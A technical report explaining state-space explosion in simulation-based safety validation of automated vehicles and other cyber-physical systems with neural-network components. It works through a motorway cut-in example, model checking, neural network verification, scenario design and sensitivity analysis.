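# State-space explosion in simulation-based validation of cyber-physical systems with learned components

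## What simulation-based validation is and what it tries to show

Cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and insulin pumps, use software to sense and control a physical process. Many newer ones contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. These components are usually neural networks, and in vehicles they often handle perception, turning camera images or laser returns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Simulation-based validation runs such a system many times in a computer model of its surroundings, under varied conditions, to find out whether it behaves dangerously and how often. The main obstacle is state-space explosion, which means that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of factors, actors and time steps, so no computer can run them all.

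Engineers use simulation because physical testing has practical limits. Track tests are expensive and slow, testers control and observe only part of what happens, and people can get hurt, according to RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) adds that failures of a mature system can be extremely rare, so a test fleet would have to drive or fly an impractical distance to encounter enough of them. Simulators, however, model reality imperfectly. The proposed UN Global Technical Regulation on automated driving requires virtual, track and real-world testing together, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE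 adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the new rules, manufacturers must also show that their virtual test tools are credible (UN News, 2026).

### One cut-in, step by step

An automated truck drives at 80 km/h in the slow lane of a motorway. A car merges in front of it from the slip road at 60 km/h. When the car's front wheel crosses into the truck's lane, the car's rear is 8 metres ahead of the truck's front. This report uses variations of this example throughout.

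A simulator runs the scenario in short time steps. At each step it computes what the truck's cameras, radar and laser scanner would pick up, optionally with noise or road spray. The perception network converts those signals into objects. Suppose it needs 0.6 seconds after the crossing to place the car in the truck's lane. The planning software then commands full braking, and a model of the truck's brakes, tyres and load calculates the truck's deceleration, here 5 m/s². Meanwhile, the car's simulated driver holds speed, accelerates away from the truck behind, or brakes for a queue ahead. The vehicles' new positions change what the sensors pick up next, and this feedback makes the simulation closed-loop. Replaying a recorded drive does not provide this feedback, because the recording stays the same whatever the truck does.

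In this run, the truck closes on the car at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The gap shrinks by 3.3 metres before the truck brakes and by another 3.1 metres (5.56² divided by 2 × 5) while it slows to the car's speed. That leaves 1.6 metres, so the run passes.

If everything else stays the same but the car's driver brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment of crossing, the truck hits the car about 1.4 seconds later, still moving 16 km/h faster than the car. Both runs start from the same scene, so a tester has to judge whole runs instead of snapshots.

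Judging needs a stated requirement. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, has one for cut-ins. It uses the time to collision, the time until contact if neither vehicle changes speed, measured when the intruding wheel is 0.3 metres over the line. The system must avoid a collision whenever

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

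where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed. The formula amounts to a vehicle that starts braking after 0.35 seconds and then slows at 6 m/s². For the truck it gives 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres; with the truck's own 5 m/s² in place of the 6, the threshold would be 0.91 seconds. The 8-metre gap is worth 1.44 seconds, so the truck has to cope.

But the cut-in rule applies only if the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the car keeps its speed. In the second run the car braked, so the rule does not apply to that crash. The crash could still count as a failure under a more general clause of the same regulation, which forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A car braking on a slip road is surely foreseeable, but someone would have to argue whether the collision was preventable.

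### The formal frame

Corso and colleagues put this set-up into a notation that covers both trucks and aircraft. It describes a system, its environment, and a safety property ψ. The state $s_t$ describes the environment at time $t$ (for example, the positions and speeds of both vehicles), and a run produces a state trajectory $s = [s_1, \ldots, s_t]$. The property applies to the entire trajectory. For two aircraft, it might be that they never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

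Whatever the tester can vary to affect the system is a disturbance: sensor noise, the weather, the other driver's foot on the brake. A sequence of disturbances over time is a disturbance trajectory, $x$. With the system and the environment held fixed, $x$ alone determines what happens, so the simulator is in effect a function:

$$s = f(x)$$

The survey calls whoever or whatever picks $x$ the adversary. The word implies no malice. In practice it is a search program.

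ψ has to be a safety property in the strict sense, a statement that some bad event never happens, because a single recorded run can then refute it. "The truck eventually reaches the depot" is a different kind of statement (a liveness property), and showing that it is false takes a formal argument, since the truck might always arrive later.

The last component is the disturbance model $p(x)$, a probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance trajectory is in real use. Experts can specify it, or engineers can fit it to recorded traffic. With this model, a tester can pursue three tasks.

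Falsification looks for any $x$ at all with $f(x) \notin \psi$, that is, any disturbance trajectory that ends in a failure. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability:

$$\arg\max_x\ p(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often a run drawn from the disturbance model fails:

$$P_{fail} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

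The symbol 𝟙 is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, so its average is the failure rate.

These are easy to confuse, but a simplified version of the cut-in shows the difference. The requirement is that the vehicles do not touch, and only two things vary. The perception network usually takes 0.6 seconds, but in one run out of 1,000 it takes a full second. The car's driver usually holds speed, but in one run out of 50 brakes at 2 m/s². If the two are independent, there are four possible runs.

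| Perception delay | Car's braking | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | none | 97.902% | 1.6 m to spare |
| 0.6 s | 2 m/s² | 1.998% | collision |
| 1.0 s | none | 0.098% | collision |
| 1.0 s | 2 m/s² | 0.002% | collision |

A falsification program may return any of the three collisions. It succeeds even if it returns the one in the bottom row, which happens twice in 100,000 cut-ins. The most likely failure, in the second row, is about a thousand times more common. The failure probability for cut-ins of this kind is the sum of the three collision probabilities, 2.1%. Converting it to a rate per kilometre would also require knowing how often such cut-ins occur.

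The failure probability depends heavily on the disturbance model. If real drivers brake in 4% of cut-ins rather than 2%, it becomes 4.1%, even though the truck is the same. The falsification result remains valid whatever the probabilities are.

### Proof, and why most testing goes without it

Verification, in the survey's usage, means proving that a system meets its requirements. Validation means making sure that it serves its purpose in the place where people will use it. The braking car shows the difference. A manufacturer could in principle verify the UN cut-in rule without a gap and still have a truck that runs into cars that slow down after merging. (Many authors use the two words more loosely.)

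Validation methods also differ in how much the tester knows about the system. White-box methods use its internals, namely its equations, its code and the weights of its networks. Black-box methods need only the ability to supply inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box methods use partial knowledge of the internals. The Stanford AI Lab describes a black-box search for failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state and controlled only the seed of its random-number generator. Such an arrangement suits a company that wants its product tested without revealing how it works.

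Only white-box methods can prove that no failure exists. Simulation-based validation gives up that guarantee because a proof has to account for every possible execution, which becomes too difficult as systems grow. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for formal verification. This is less true now, at least for networks verified on their own.

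The evidence comes from an annual contest for verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and the tool must either prove the claim or find an input that breaks it within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. Four hundred of the problems concerned image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The winner left only 209 problems open, so it must have settled at least 191 of these, which shows that having millions of parameters no longer by itself puts a network out of reach.

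A typical claim to be proved is that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph, often about 1/255 of the brightness range, will alter its label. Each new photograph needs a new proof. The contest includes the more modern designs only in small versions. Its vision transformers, the type of network behind much current image recognition, have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its object detector is a cut-down version of the YOLO design that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The best tool can fail to reach an answer even for networks trained specifically to be robust. In a trial of 60,000 such claims, Ladner and colleagues report, 5% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for the hardest network. The tools also make mistakes. The fourth-placed one gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

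Proof works best when a network's inputs are physical quantities. The contest's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's state, so a claim can cover a whole region of possible encounters. The truck's perception network takes in pixels, and nobody knows how to write "every image of a car cutting in" as a set of limits on pixel values. One benchmark avoids this problem by using a second network that generates road images from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead. A tool can then prove that the estimated distance stays close to the true one for every image the second network can generate, but a real camera may produce images outside that set.

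All of this concerns a network in isolation, but the requirement concerns the truck. Researchers have methods for a neural controller in a loop with a model of the machine it controls, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points to a separate competition for them. Adding learned perception to that loop is harder. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines proof with statistics. It uses data to bound the perception error in each region of the state space, at a confidence the user chooses, and then computes every state the machine could reach given errors within those bounds. Its most realistic case is a one-tenth-scale racing car with known dynamics and a laser scanner. A full-size truck in traffic, with several large networks and other drivers who react, is far more complex.

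So testers mostly treat such systems as black boxes and accept weaker results. Any failure a black-box search finds is real, at least in the simulator. If the search finds none, confidence grows with the number of runs, but the Stanford AI Lab lists how much confidence is justified as an open question in the field.

### Scenarios and the operational design domain

Testers split driving into scenarios. Ulbrich and colleagues define a scene as a snapshot of the road, the moving objects and the actors at one moment, and a scenario as the development from scene to scene over time, together with the actors' actions and goals (cited in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, 2024).

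Menzel and colleagues (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail for scenarios that most of the field now uses. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car joining from the slip road and cutting in ahead of the truck. A logical scenario expresses this as parameter ranges, for example a truck speed of 60 to 90 km/h, a car speed of 40 to 90 km/h and a gap of 5 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, such as 80 km/h, 60 km/h and 8 metres. Neurohr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, call a concrete scenario with pass/fail criteria a test case.

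Even a concrete scenario leaves the outcome open because, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes, it does not specify what the system under test will do. How much else it leaves open is less settled than the scheme suggests. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) criticizes the term for covering both scenarios that fix full trajectories and scenarios that fix only attributes such as the starting gap. The difference matters in closed-loop simulation, because the car's driver cannot react to the truck if the script fixes the car's whole path in advance. But when the script fixes only the starting values, the two runs worked through above, one safe and one a collision, are the same concrete scenario.

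The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and traffic, in which the system is designed to work. It sets the outer limit on the scenarios to test. For lane keeping under United Nations rules, the ODD includes only roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, at speeds up to 130 km/h. A narrow ODD excludes whole families of scenarios, such as those with oncoming traffic, but some scenarios that it seems to exclude must still be tested. Although pedestrians are banned from these roads, the same regulation requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it.

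## Working out how large the space is

Once an engineer has an ODD and a requirement, the next step is to estimate how many different situations they cover, because that number determines which methods are worth trying. A simulator can run a few thousand situations in a day or two, so there is no need to choose among them. For a machine that drives or flies among others, there are usually far too many to run, and it helps to know why. Computer scientists ran into the same growth in the 1980s, in programs and circuits that involve no physics, and they made much progress in dealing with it.

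### State explosion in model checking

Model checking is an automatic method for proving that a program or circuit meets a requirement. Clarke and Emerson developed it in the United States in the early 1980s, and Sifakis developed it independently in France, as the three recount in *Model Checking*. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, and writes the requirement in a formal logic. The model checker then searches all the states the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it usually returns the sequence of moves that led there, which engineers value as much as the proofs.

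A system of $n$ components that run in parallel, each with $m$ states, can have $m^n$ joint states. Ten pumps in a chemical plant, each off, starting, running, stopping or faulty, can have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states, and an eleventh pump raises that to almost 49 million. Emerson thought that listing states one by one might work for systems with about a million states.

In 1987 Ken McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a model checker could store a whole set of states as a logical formula instead of listing them, using a compact form called a binary decision diagram. If a system has 100 on/off variables, the set of all states in which the first variable is off has about 6 × 10²⁹ members, but its formula only has to test that one variable. This made it possible to check some systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements handled more than 10¹²⁰. The method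 works as long as the sets have simple descriptions, but some do not. For example, the diagram for the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the variables.

Symmetry lets a model checker treat equivalent states as one. If the ten pumps are identical and the requirement is that no more than three run at once, only the number of pumps in each state matters. The 9,765,625 joint states then fall into 1,001 groups, and the model checker needs one representative of each. *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) explains that the checker can build the reduced system directly from the program, without holding the full system in memory. The requirement must be symmetric too. "Pump 3 never fails" singles out one pump, which leaves 3,575 groups. The checker must also be able to tell whether two states belong to the same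 group, which *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries* (2010) describes as a key difficulty.

Abstraction discards detail. For the truck and the merging car, an engineer might keep only whether the gap is long or short and whether the truck is closing. The abstract system must allow everything the full system can do, so any safety property that holds for the abstract system also holds for the full one. But the abstract system can also violate properties that the full system satisfies. Without braking distances, a closing truck at a short gap may hit the car, so the model checker reports a collision. When the tool replays that collision in the full model, the truck slows in time with 1.6 metres to spare. The alarm was spurious, so the tool splits "short gap" into finer ranges and checks again. This loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, became a standard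 part of software model checkers, including one at Microsoft.

A further technique, bounded model checking, searches only for violations that can occur within a fixed number of steps. Clarke describes a solver that took 69 seconds to find the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in a circuit with 9,510 memory elements. The number of conceivable states of that circuit has more than 2,800 digits. If the search finds no violation, one may still occur after more steps.

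### Why the remedies carry over poorly

All of this suits finite systems with a regular structure. When the three inventors wrote their account, 27 years after the first papers, Clarke still listed hybrid systems among the open challenges. In these systems, physical quantities change continuously while software switches between modes. Sifakis added that engineers validated even a wireless sensor network node with physical prototypes or improvised simulation.

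A truck's speed can take any value in its range. An engineer can divide each such quantity into intervals, but six quantities with 100 intervals each produce 10¹² cells. A cell also does not behave like a single state, because two points in the same cell can be in different cells a moment later. The verification contest that Ladner and colleagues report on includes a set of problems that require a proof over an entire bounded state space, and the systems in that set have two to six dimensions. Decision diagrams are poorly suited to multiplication, which makes braking distance hard to represent because it depends on the square of speed.

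Symmetry reduction helps most when a system has many interchangeable components with few states each, like the pumps. It helps less in traffic, where there are few cars and each has many states. The four cars around the truck may be interchangeable, but there are only 24 ways to swap them, so symmetry shrinks the state space by at most a factor of 24, however many positions and speeds each car can have. Abstraction refinement must end for a finite system, at the latest when each abstract state contains only one concrete state, but for a continuous system the splitting can go on forever.

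The nearest continuous equivalent of model checking is reachability analysis, which computes, for each time step, a region certain to contain every state the machine could be in. According to *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, the explosion recurs here as a growing number of branches. The regions have to be overestimates, and the excess builds up from step to step. A large region can span two modes of the controller, such as cruising and avoiding an obstacle, and the tool must then follow each mode in a separate branch. Merging branches whose regions overlap limits their number but makes the regions larger.

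A camera makes this much harder, because the analysis would need a mathematical model of how each state of the world produces an image, and nobody has one that is both accurate and simple enough to work with.

### Where the growth comes from

A tester who gives up on proof still has to choose runs from the same enormous space. The space grows most obviously with the number of factors, because their options multiply. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios, defines a scenario by seven choices, including the road layout, the weather and the driver's behaviour. Three options for each would give 2,187 scenarios, and ten would give ten million. In the driving simulator of *TerraZero* (2026), users can switch on any subset of eight generators of road users. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible subsets, each of which can be combined with any values the other settings allow.

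A count like this covers only the factors that somebody wrote down. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) ask whether a valet-parking robot would notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath it. They regard such unforeseen conditions as a separate difficulty from the exponential number of combinations of foreseen ones.

Every additional road user adds its own factors. Suppose four quantities describe a neighbouring car, namely its distance from the truck, its speed, its sideways movement and how hard its driver brakes. With five levels for each quantity, one car has 625 possible descriptions, two have 390,625 and four have about 153 billion, or 6.4 billion if the cars are interchangeable. Studying the cars one at a time is not enough, because drivers react to one another.

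Time is less obvious. Corso and colleagues point out that failures of these systems are trajectories, which makes the search space combinatorially large. Suppose the truck misjudges the car's position at every time step, by −1, 0 or +1 unit lengthwise and by −1, 0 or +1 unit sideways. Each step then has nine possible disturbances, and 20 steps have

$$9^{20} = 3^{40} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

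disturbance trajectories.

Model checking largely avoids this kind of growth, because many paths lead to the same state and the tool needs to examine that state only once. If only the running total of the errors mattered, all those trajectories would end in 41 × 41 = 1,681 different states. A tester with a black-box simulator can rarely take advantage of this, because the truck's tracking software stores earlier errors and may respond to their order, and the tester cannot inspect its memory to check.

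Raw sensor input adds far more to the size of the space than anything else. One image classifier in the verification contest takes 150,528 input values, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. With 256 brightness levels per value, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Almost all of them are noise that no camera would record, so this number is a poor guide to how many tests a truck needs. But because it is so large, the tester has to decide where to introduce disturbances. The tester can vary what produces the image, such as sun and spray, which adds a handful of factors, or can skip the image and disturb the list of objects that the perception network would have produced, as in the 20-step example. The second option replaces 150,528 values with two, but it requires knowing what errors the network actually makes.

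### What learned components add

A tester can usually tell from a conventional program's code where its behaviour changes. Suppose the program brakes fully when the time to collision is below 0.9 seconds, gently when it is between 0.9 and 2 seconds, and otherwise not at all. The tester can divide the inputs into three equivalence classes, groups that the program treats alike, and try a few values from each, mostly close to the thresholds. Learned systems have no such code to read, only millions of interacting parameters. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls them opaque.

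A network has something like a program's branches, because a neuron of the common type is either on or off for a given input. One small network for avoiding aircraft collisions has 300 neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns. Its five inputs cannot produce all of these patterns, and those that do occur have no built-in meaning such as "below 0.9 seconds".

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes restoring some readable structure by having the perception software produce an explicit description of objects and the relations between them. Engineers can then write requirements and tests over that description. This seems sensible for a truck, whose planner needs such a description anyway. The difficulty remains, however, because perception errors carry over into the description, as the paper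 acknowledges.

Tiny changes in the input can also change a network's output sharply. The contest report gives figures for image classifiers trained specifically to resist such changes. One classifier labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. The leading tool could prove for only 66.0% of the pictures that changing any or all of the values by up to 2/255 of the brightness range would not alter the correct label, and it ran out of time on another 6.6%. So for at least 10.9% of the pictures, the network labels the picture correctly but mislabels a nearly identical one.

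Random noise would seldom produce those pictures, and a truck's camera may never capture them. The figures still undermine the assumption that what holds at two test points also holds between them. Physics often supports that assumption. For example, if the truck copes with a gap of 8 metres, it also copes with 10, other things being equal. At 8 metres, it has 0.88 seconds to recognise the car before it must brake. If the perception network recognises the car in time with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon and at 20 degrees, it will probably do so at 15, but this is not guaranteed.

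Retraining a learned component can change every parameter at once, so in principle it invalidates every earlier pass. Earlier failures keep some value as the first tests to try on the new version. When a programmer changes one function in ordinary code, by contrast, engineers can work out which parts of the program depend on it and repeat only the tests for those parts. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a learned component's specifications under version control, together with the model, its training data and the ODD. This shows which results belong to which version, but engineers still have to rerun the tests.

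Learned components are not the root cause of the explosion, however. Harel and colleagues argue that many of the challenges would remain even if engineers used only conventional programs, or if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning. The numbers above fit this argument, because nearly all of them come from other drivers, the weather and the passage of time, which a truck without neural networks would also face.

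### What the count costs

The motorway cut-in might vary in ten factors: the truck's speed and load; the car's type, speed, sideways speed and braking; the gap; the road's friction; the amount of spray; and the height of the sun. At five levels each, these give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 concrete scenarios, the same as the number of joint states in the pump example. Symmetry does not reduce this count as it did for the pumps, because factors such as load and sun height are not interchangeable.

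In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 simulations of a commercial truck's driving software, which averaged about 47 seconds each. At that rate, the whole grid would take 14.6 machine-years, or a little over five days on a thousand machines. At $1.20 per machine-hour, it would cost roughly $154,000. A truck maker can afford that, but perhaps not after every retraining.

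Suppose the tests also vary five more factors, at five levels each: the road's gradient, its curvature, worn lane markings, dirt on the camera and how long the car's driver waits before braking. This multiplies the number of scenarios by 5⁵ = 3,125. The thousand machines would then need about 46 years, at a cost of $480 million.

| What the tester wants to run | Number of runs | Time at 47 seconds a run |
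|---|---|---|
| Ten factors, five levels each | 9.8 million | 5 days on 1,000 machines |
| Fifteen factors, five levels each | 31 billion | 46 years on 1,000 machines |
| Nine possible disturbances at each of 20 steps | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 18 million years on a million machines |

Going from one machine to a thousand allows about four more five-level factors to be tested in the same time, or three more time steps with nine possible disturbances each. Parallel computing can therefore make a small grid feasible, but it can't keep up with exponential growth. Ten million runs is more manageable than it sounds, so it is worth calculating the total computing time before ruling out a grid.

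Even a grid small enough to run is coarse. Five evenly spaced gaps between 5 and 60 metres lie 13.75 metres apart. With the truck at 80 km/h, the car at a steady 60 km/h and a perception delay of 0.6 seconds, the outcome changes from collision to safe at a gap of 6.4 metres, but the grid has no value between 5 and 18.75 metres. Spacing the gaps one metre apart would take 56 levels instead of five and multiply the number of runs by about eleven. When neighbouring grid points give different results, the tester knows where to look more closely, but gets no sign of a narrow band of failures between two points that both pass.

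Missing factors are a worse problem. If two runs with identical settings end differently, something that matters is not on the list. A tester who had left out the car's braking would see the 8-metre cut-in pass once and end in a crash the next time. Random numbers in the simulator can also cause this, in which case the random seed belongs on the list. An incident on the road that no combination of settings will reproduce also suggests a missing factor. The count can also be too high, since it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as heavy spray on a dry road.

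### Too many cases, failures too rare, runs too slow

A test campaign can get stuck for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. People often treat these reasons as a single problem of scale.

A large number of cases makes it hard to run them all, but it matters little to someone who draws runs at random. If one in ten of the 1.2 × 10¹⁹ disturbance trajectories ended in a collision, 50 random runs would include at least one collision with a probability of 99.5%. That probability would be the same in a space a billion times larger with the same proportion of collisions. Testers can reduce the number of cases by leaving out factors that do not matter before running anything, and then choosing fewer combinations of the rest, for example with covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of values for any two or three factors. Coverage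 measurements then show how much of the space the tests have reached.

Failures can be hard to find by random testing even when the space is tiny. The simplified cut-in with two perception delays and two braking levels had only four possible runs, so running all four would reveal every collision. A tester who drew runs at random would need 50,000 on average to get the combination of slow perception and a braking car, which would take 27 days on one machine. Real systems tend to have both a space too large to enumerate and failures too rare to find by chance. Sifakis says safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or one failure in some 11,400 years of continuous use. Testers can look for such failures with search methods that steer towards danger. To estimate how often failures occur, they need sampling methods that produce dangerous runs more often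 than reality does and then correct for the difference.

Slow runs are the most straightforward difficulty, since halving the time per run halves the total simulation time, whatever the method. Using more machines or a simpler simulator also helps. *SimFusion* (2026) saves computing time by running a slow, detailed simulator only on selected scenarios and a faster one on the rest. This makes sense only if the two simulators produce failures in the same scenarios often enough, or differ in a predictable way, so the evaluation starts by comparing their results on the same scenarios. Faster runs do not show whether either simulator matches real driving, which is a question of fidelity.

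## Shrinking the space before running anything

A tester can remove much of the space before running any simulations. The tester bounds the operational design domain (ODD), lists the types of scenario that can occur inside it, gives each type parameters with ranges, removes combinations that cannot occur, and drops parameters that hardly affect the result. Splitting the system into parts and testing them separately can reduce the space even more. Each reduction rests on an assumption about the system or its surroundings. If the assumption is wrong, the reduced tests cannot reveal the failures in the cases it excluded, so the tester has to check for those failures separately.

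### From the design domain to parameter ranges

The first step is to bound the operational design domain (ODD). If the truck's manufacturer restricts the ODD to motorways in daylight without snow or ice, the search space no longer includes crossroads, night driving or the lowest friction values.

The saving is valid only while the truck stays inside the ODD. A driver may switch the system on elsewhere if the software allows it, and a dry afternoon can turn into a wet evening during one trip. Even short excursions can account for most of the risk. Suppose the truck fails once in 100 million hours inside the ODD and once in 10,000 hours outside it. If it spends one hour in 1,000 outside, it fails about once in 9 million hours overall, which is 11 times as often as tests inside the ODD suggest. The tester therefore needs some runs that cross the boundary, for example with dusk falling during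 a cut-in, to check whether the truck detects the change and hands over or stops. Logs from trucks in service show how often they leave the ODD.

*Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) derives scenario types from the possible positions of cars, which avoids the gaps in lists based on memory or accident reports. The tested car occupies the middle cell of a three-by-three grid on a motorway. Two other cars can each occupy any of the eight outer cells at one moment and any of them at a later one, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible developments. A cut-in, for example, is a move from a cell diagonally ahead to the cell directly ahead.

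Each scenario type then needs parameters. In *Finding Needles in Haystack*, Maqbool and Roßmann (2023) use only three for a cut-in from the left: the other car's starting position, up to 30 metres behind the tested car; its relative speed; and the time it starts to change lanes, between 0.5 and 3 seconds into the run. They count a run as critical if the time to collision falls below one second. They start with 64 grid points, which is what four values per parameter would give.

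The tester has to watch for ranges that are too narrow as well as for missing factors. The logical scenario for the truck has a minimum gap of 5 metres, although some drivers cut in closer. If failures cluster at the edge of a range, the tester should widen the range.

### Removing what cannot happen

The ten-factor cut-in grid has 9,765,625 scenarios, some of which combine spray with a dry road. If two of the five friction levels are dry, only 17 of the 25 pairs of friction and spray can occur, and the grid shrinks by 32% to 6,640,625 scenarios. This reduction is modest compared with dropping a five-level factor, which removes 80%.

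Constraints remove far more of the space when they apply at every time step. If the merging car's driver can press the brake to any of five levels in each of 20 steps, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible braking sequences. If the pedal can move by at most one level per step, only 912 million remain, about 100,000 times fewer.

Testers rely on a solver to find the sequences that satisfy all the rules, because doing this by hand is impractical. They use a scenario language to describe what should happen. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, for example, an overtaking scenario might require a car to start 10 to 20 metres behind another, pass on the left, and end 5 to 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The description leaves the exact speeds and paths open.

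RoadLogic (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*) is an open-source tool that turns such descriptions into simulations. It converts the description into a sequence of conditions. A solver then searches for a second-by-second plan on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide. The plan must meet the tester's conditions and follow general rules that keep vehicles on the road and within speed limits, and forbid collisions and lane changes in consecutive steps. A motion planner converts the plan into paths that real vehicles could drive. After the simulation, a monitor rejects the run if it doesn't match the description.

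In a trial with seven descriptions and ten runs of each, every run matched its description, and most took minutes to produce. But the runs were very similar, because the solver tended to change only the last step of the previous plan to make a new one. When Bartocci and colleagues drew parameters such as the starting distance at random before each search, the runs became more varied, but some failed to match and others timed out. A solver may therefore satisfy every constraint but explore only a small part of the space the constraints allow.

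Constraints can also exclude dangerous scenarios. In the motorway model of Goyal and colleagues, vehicles in the same lane must stay more than 7 metres apart. If a tester applied a 7-metre minimum to the gap in the truck's cut-in, no run with a steady car and a perception delay of 0.6 seconds would end in a collision, because the truck only fails at gaps below 6.4 metres. Comparing the rules with recorded traffic exposes such mistakes, because any rule that forbids something a real driver did is wrong.

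Goyal and colleagues use VIVAS, a tool that generates scenarios with a model checker. For each planned development of positions, the model checker tries to prove that the development is impossible. If it is possible, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of manoeuvres that produces the development, and this sequence becomes the test. They selected 144 of the 4,096 developments as interesting, and the model checker found a sequence for each in less than 10 seconds on average.

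They then ran each sequence in the driving simulator CARLA, with InterFuser, a learned driving system, controlling the tested car. The other two cars started 3.5 metres ahead of it, level with it, or 3.5 metres behind it. This made 432 runs, which took about 22 hours in total.

| Start of the other cars | Runs | Runs that reached the planned positions | Runs in which the tested car hit a car in front |
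|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m ahead | 144 | 68 | 3 |
| Level | 144 | 73 | 17 |
| 3.5 m behind | 144 | 45 | 54 |

Only 81 of the 144 developments occurred as planned in at least one run. During model checking, the tested car had a constant speed, but InterFuser's speed varied by up to 1 m/s either way. The simulated cars could also accelerate and brake much harder than the cars in the abstract model. Collisions occurred in 61 of the 144 scenarios, but in 36 of those 61 they occurred only in runs that deviated from the plan.

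Starting the other cars 7 metres further back raised the number of collisions from 3 to 54, even though the starting position does not affect which developments are possible in the abstract model. The results apply only to easy conditions, because every run took place at noon in clear weather, at about 18 km/h.

### Dropping factors that hardly matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each factor affects the result. The simplest version changes one factor at a time. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) notes that this misses the joint effects of changing several factors together.

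The cut-in shows how serious this can be. The truck still drives at 80 km/h and the car at 60 km/h, but the gap is now 13 metres.

| Perception delay | Car's braking | Gap the truck needs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | none | 6.4 m | 6.6 m |
| 1.0 s | none | 8.6 m | 4.4 m |
| 0.6 s | 2 m/s² | 11.3 m | 1.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 2 m/s² | 16.1 m | −3.1 m (collision) |

Starting from the top row, a tester who changes only the delay or only the braking sees no collision. If the tester then fixes the delay at 0.6 seconds because it has the smaller effect, no run at this gap will reveal the collision.

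Global sensitivity analysis varies all factors together. The most rigorous version, according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), uses Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of a result $Y$ among the factors $X_i$. Each factor has two:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\sim i}])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

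The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the output variance that factor $X_i$ explains by itself. The total index $S_{Ti}$ also includes the share due to its interactions with the other factors, $X_{\sim i}$. Only a low total index justifies dropping a factor.

Suppose, as before, that perception is slow in one cut-in out of 1,000 and the car brakes in one out of 50, and let $Y$ be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. At the 13-metre gap, the delay and the braking have total indices of 99.9% and 98%, but their first-order indices are 2% and 0.1%, which make both look negligible.

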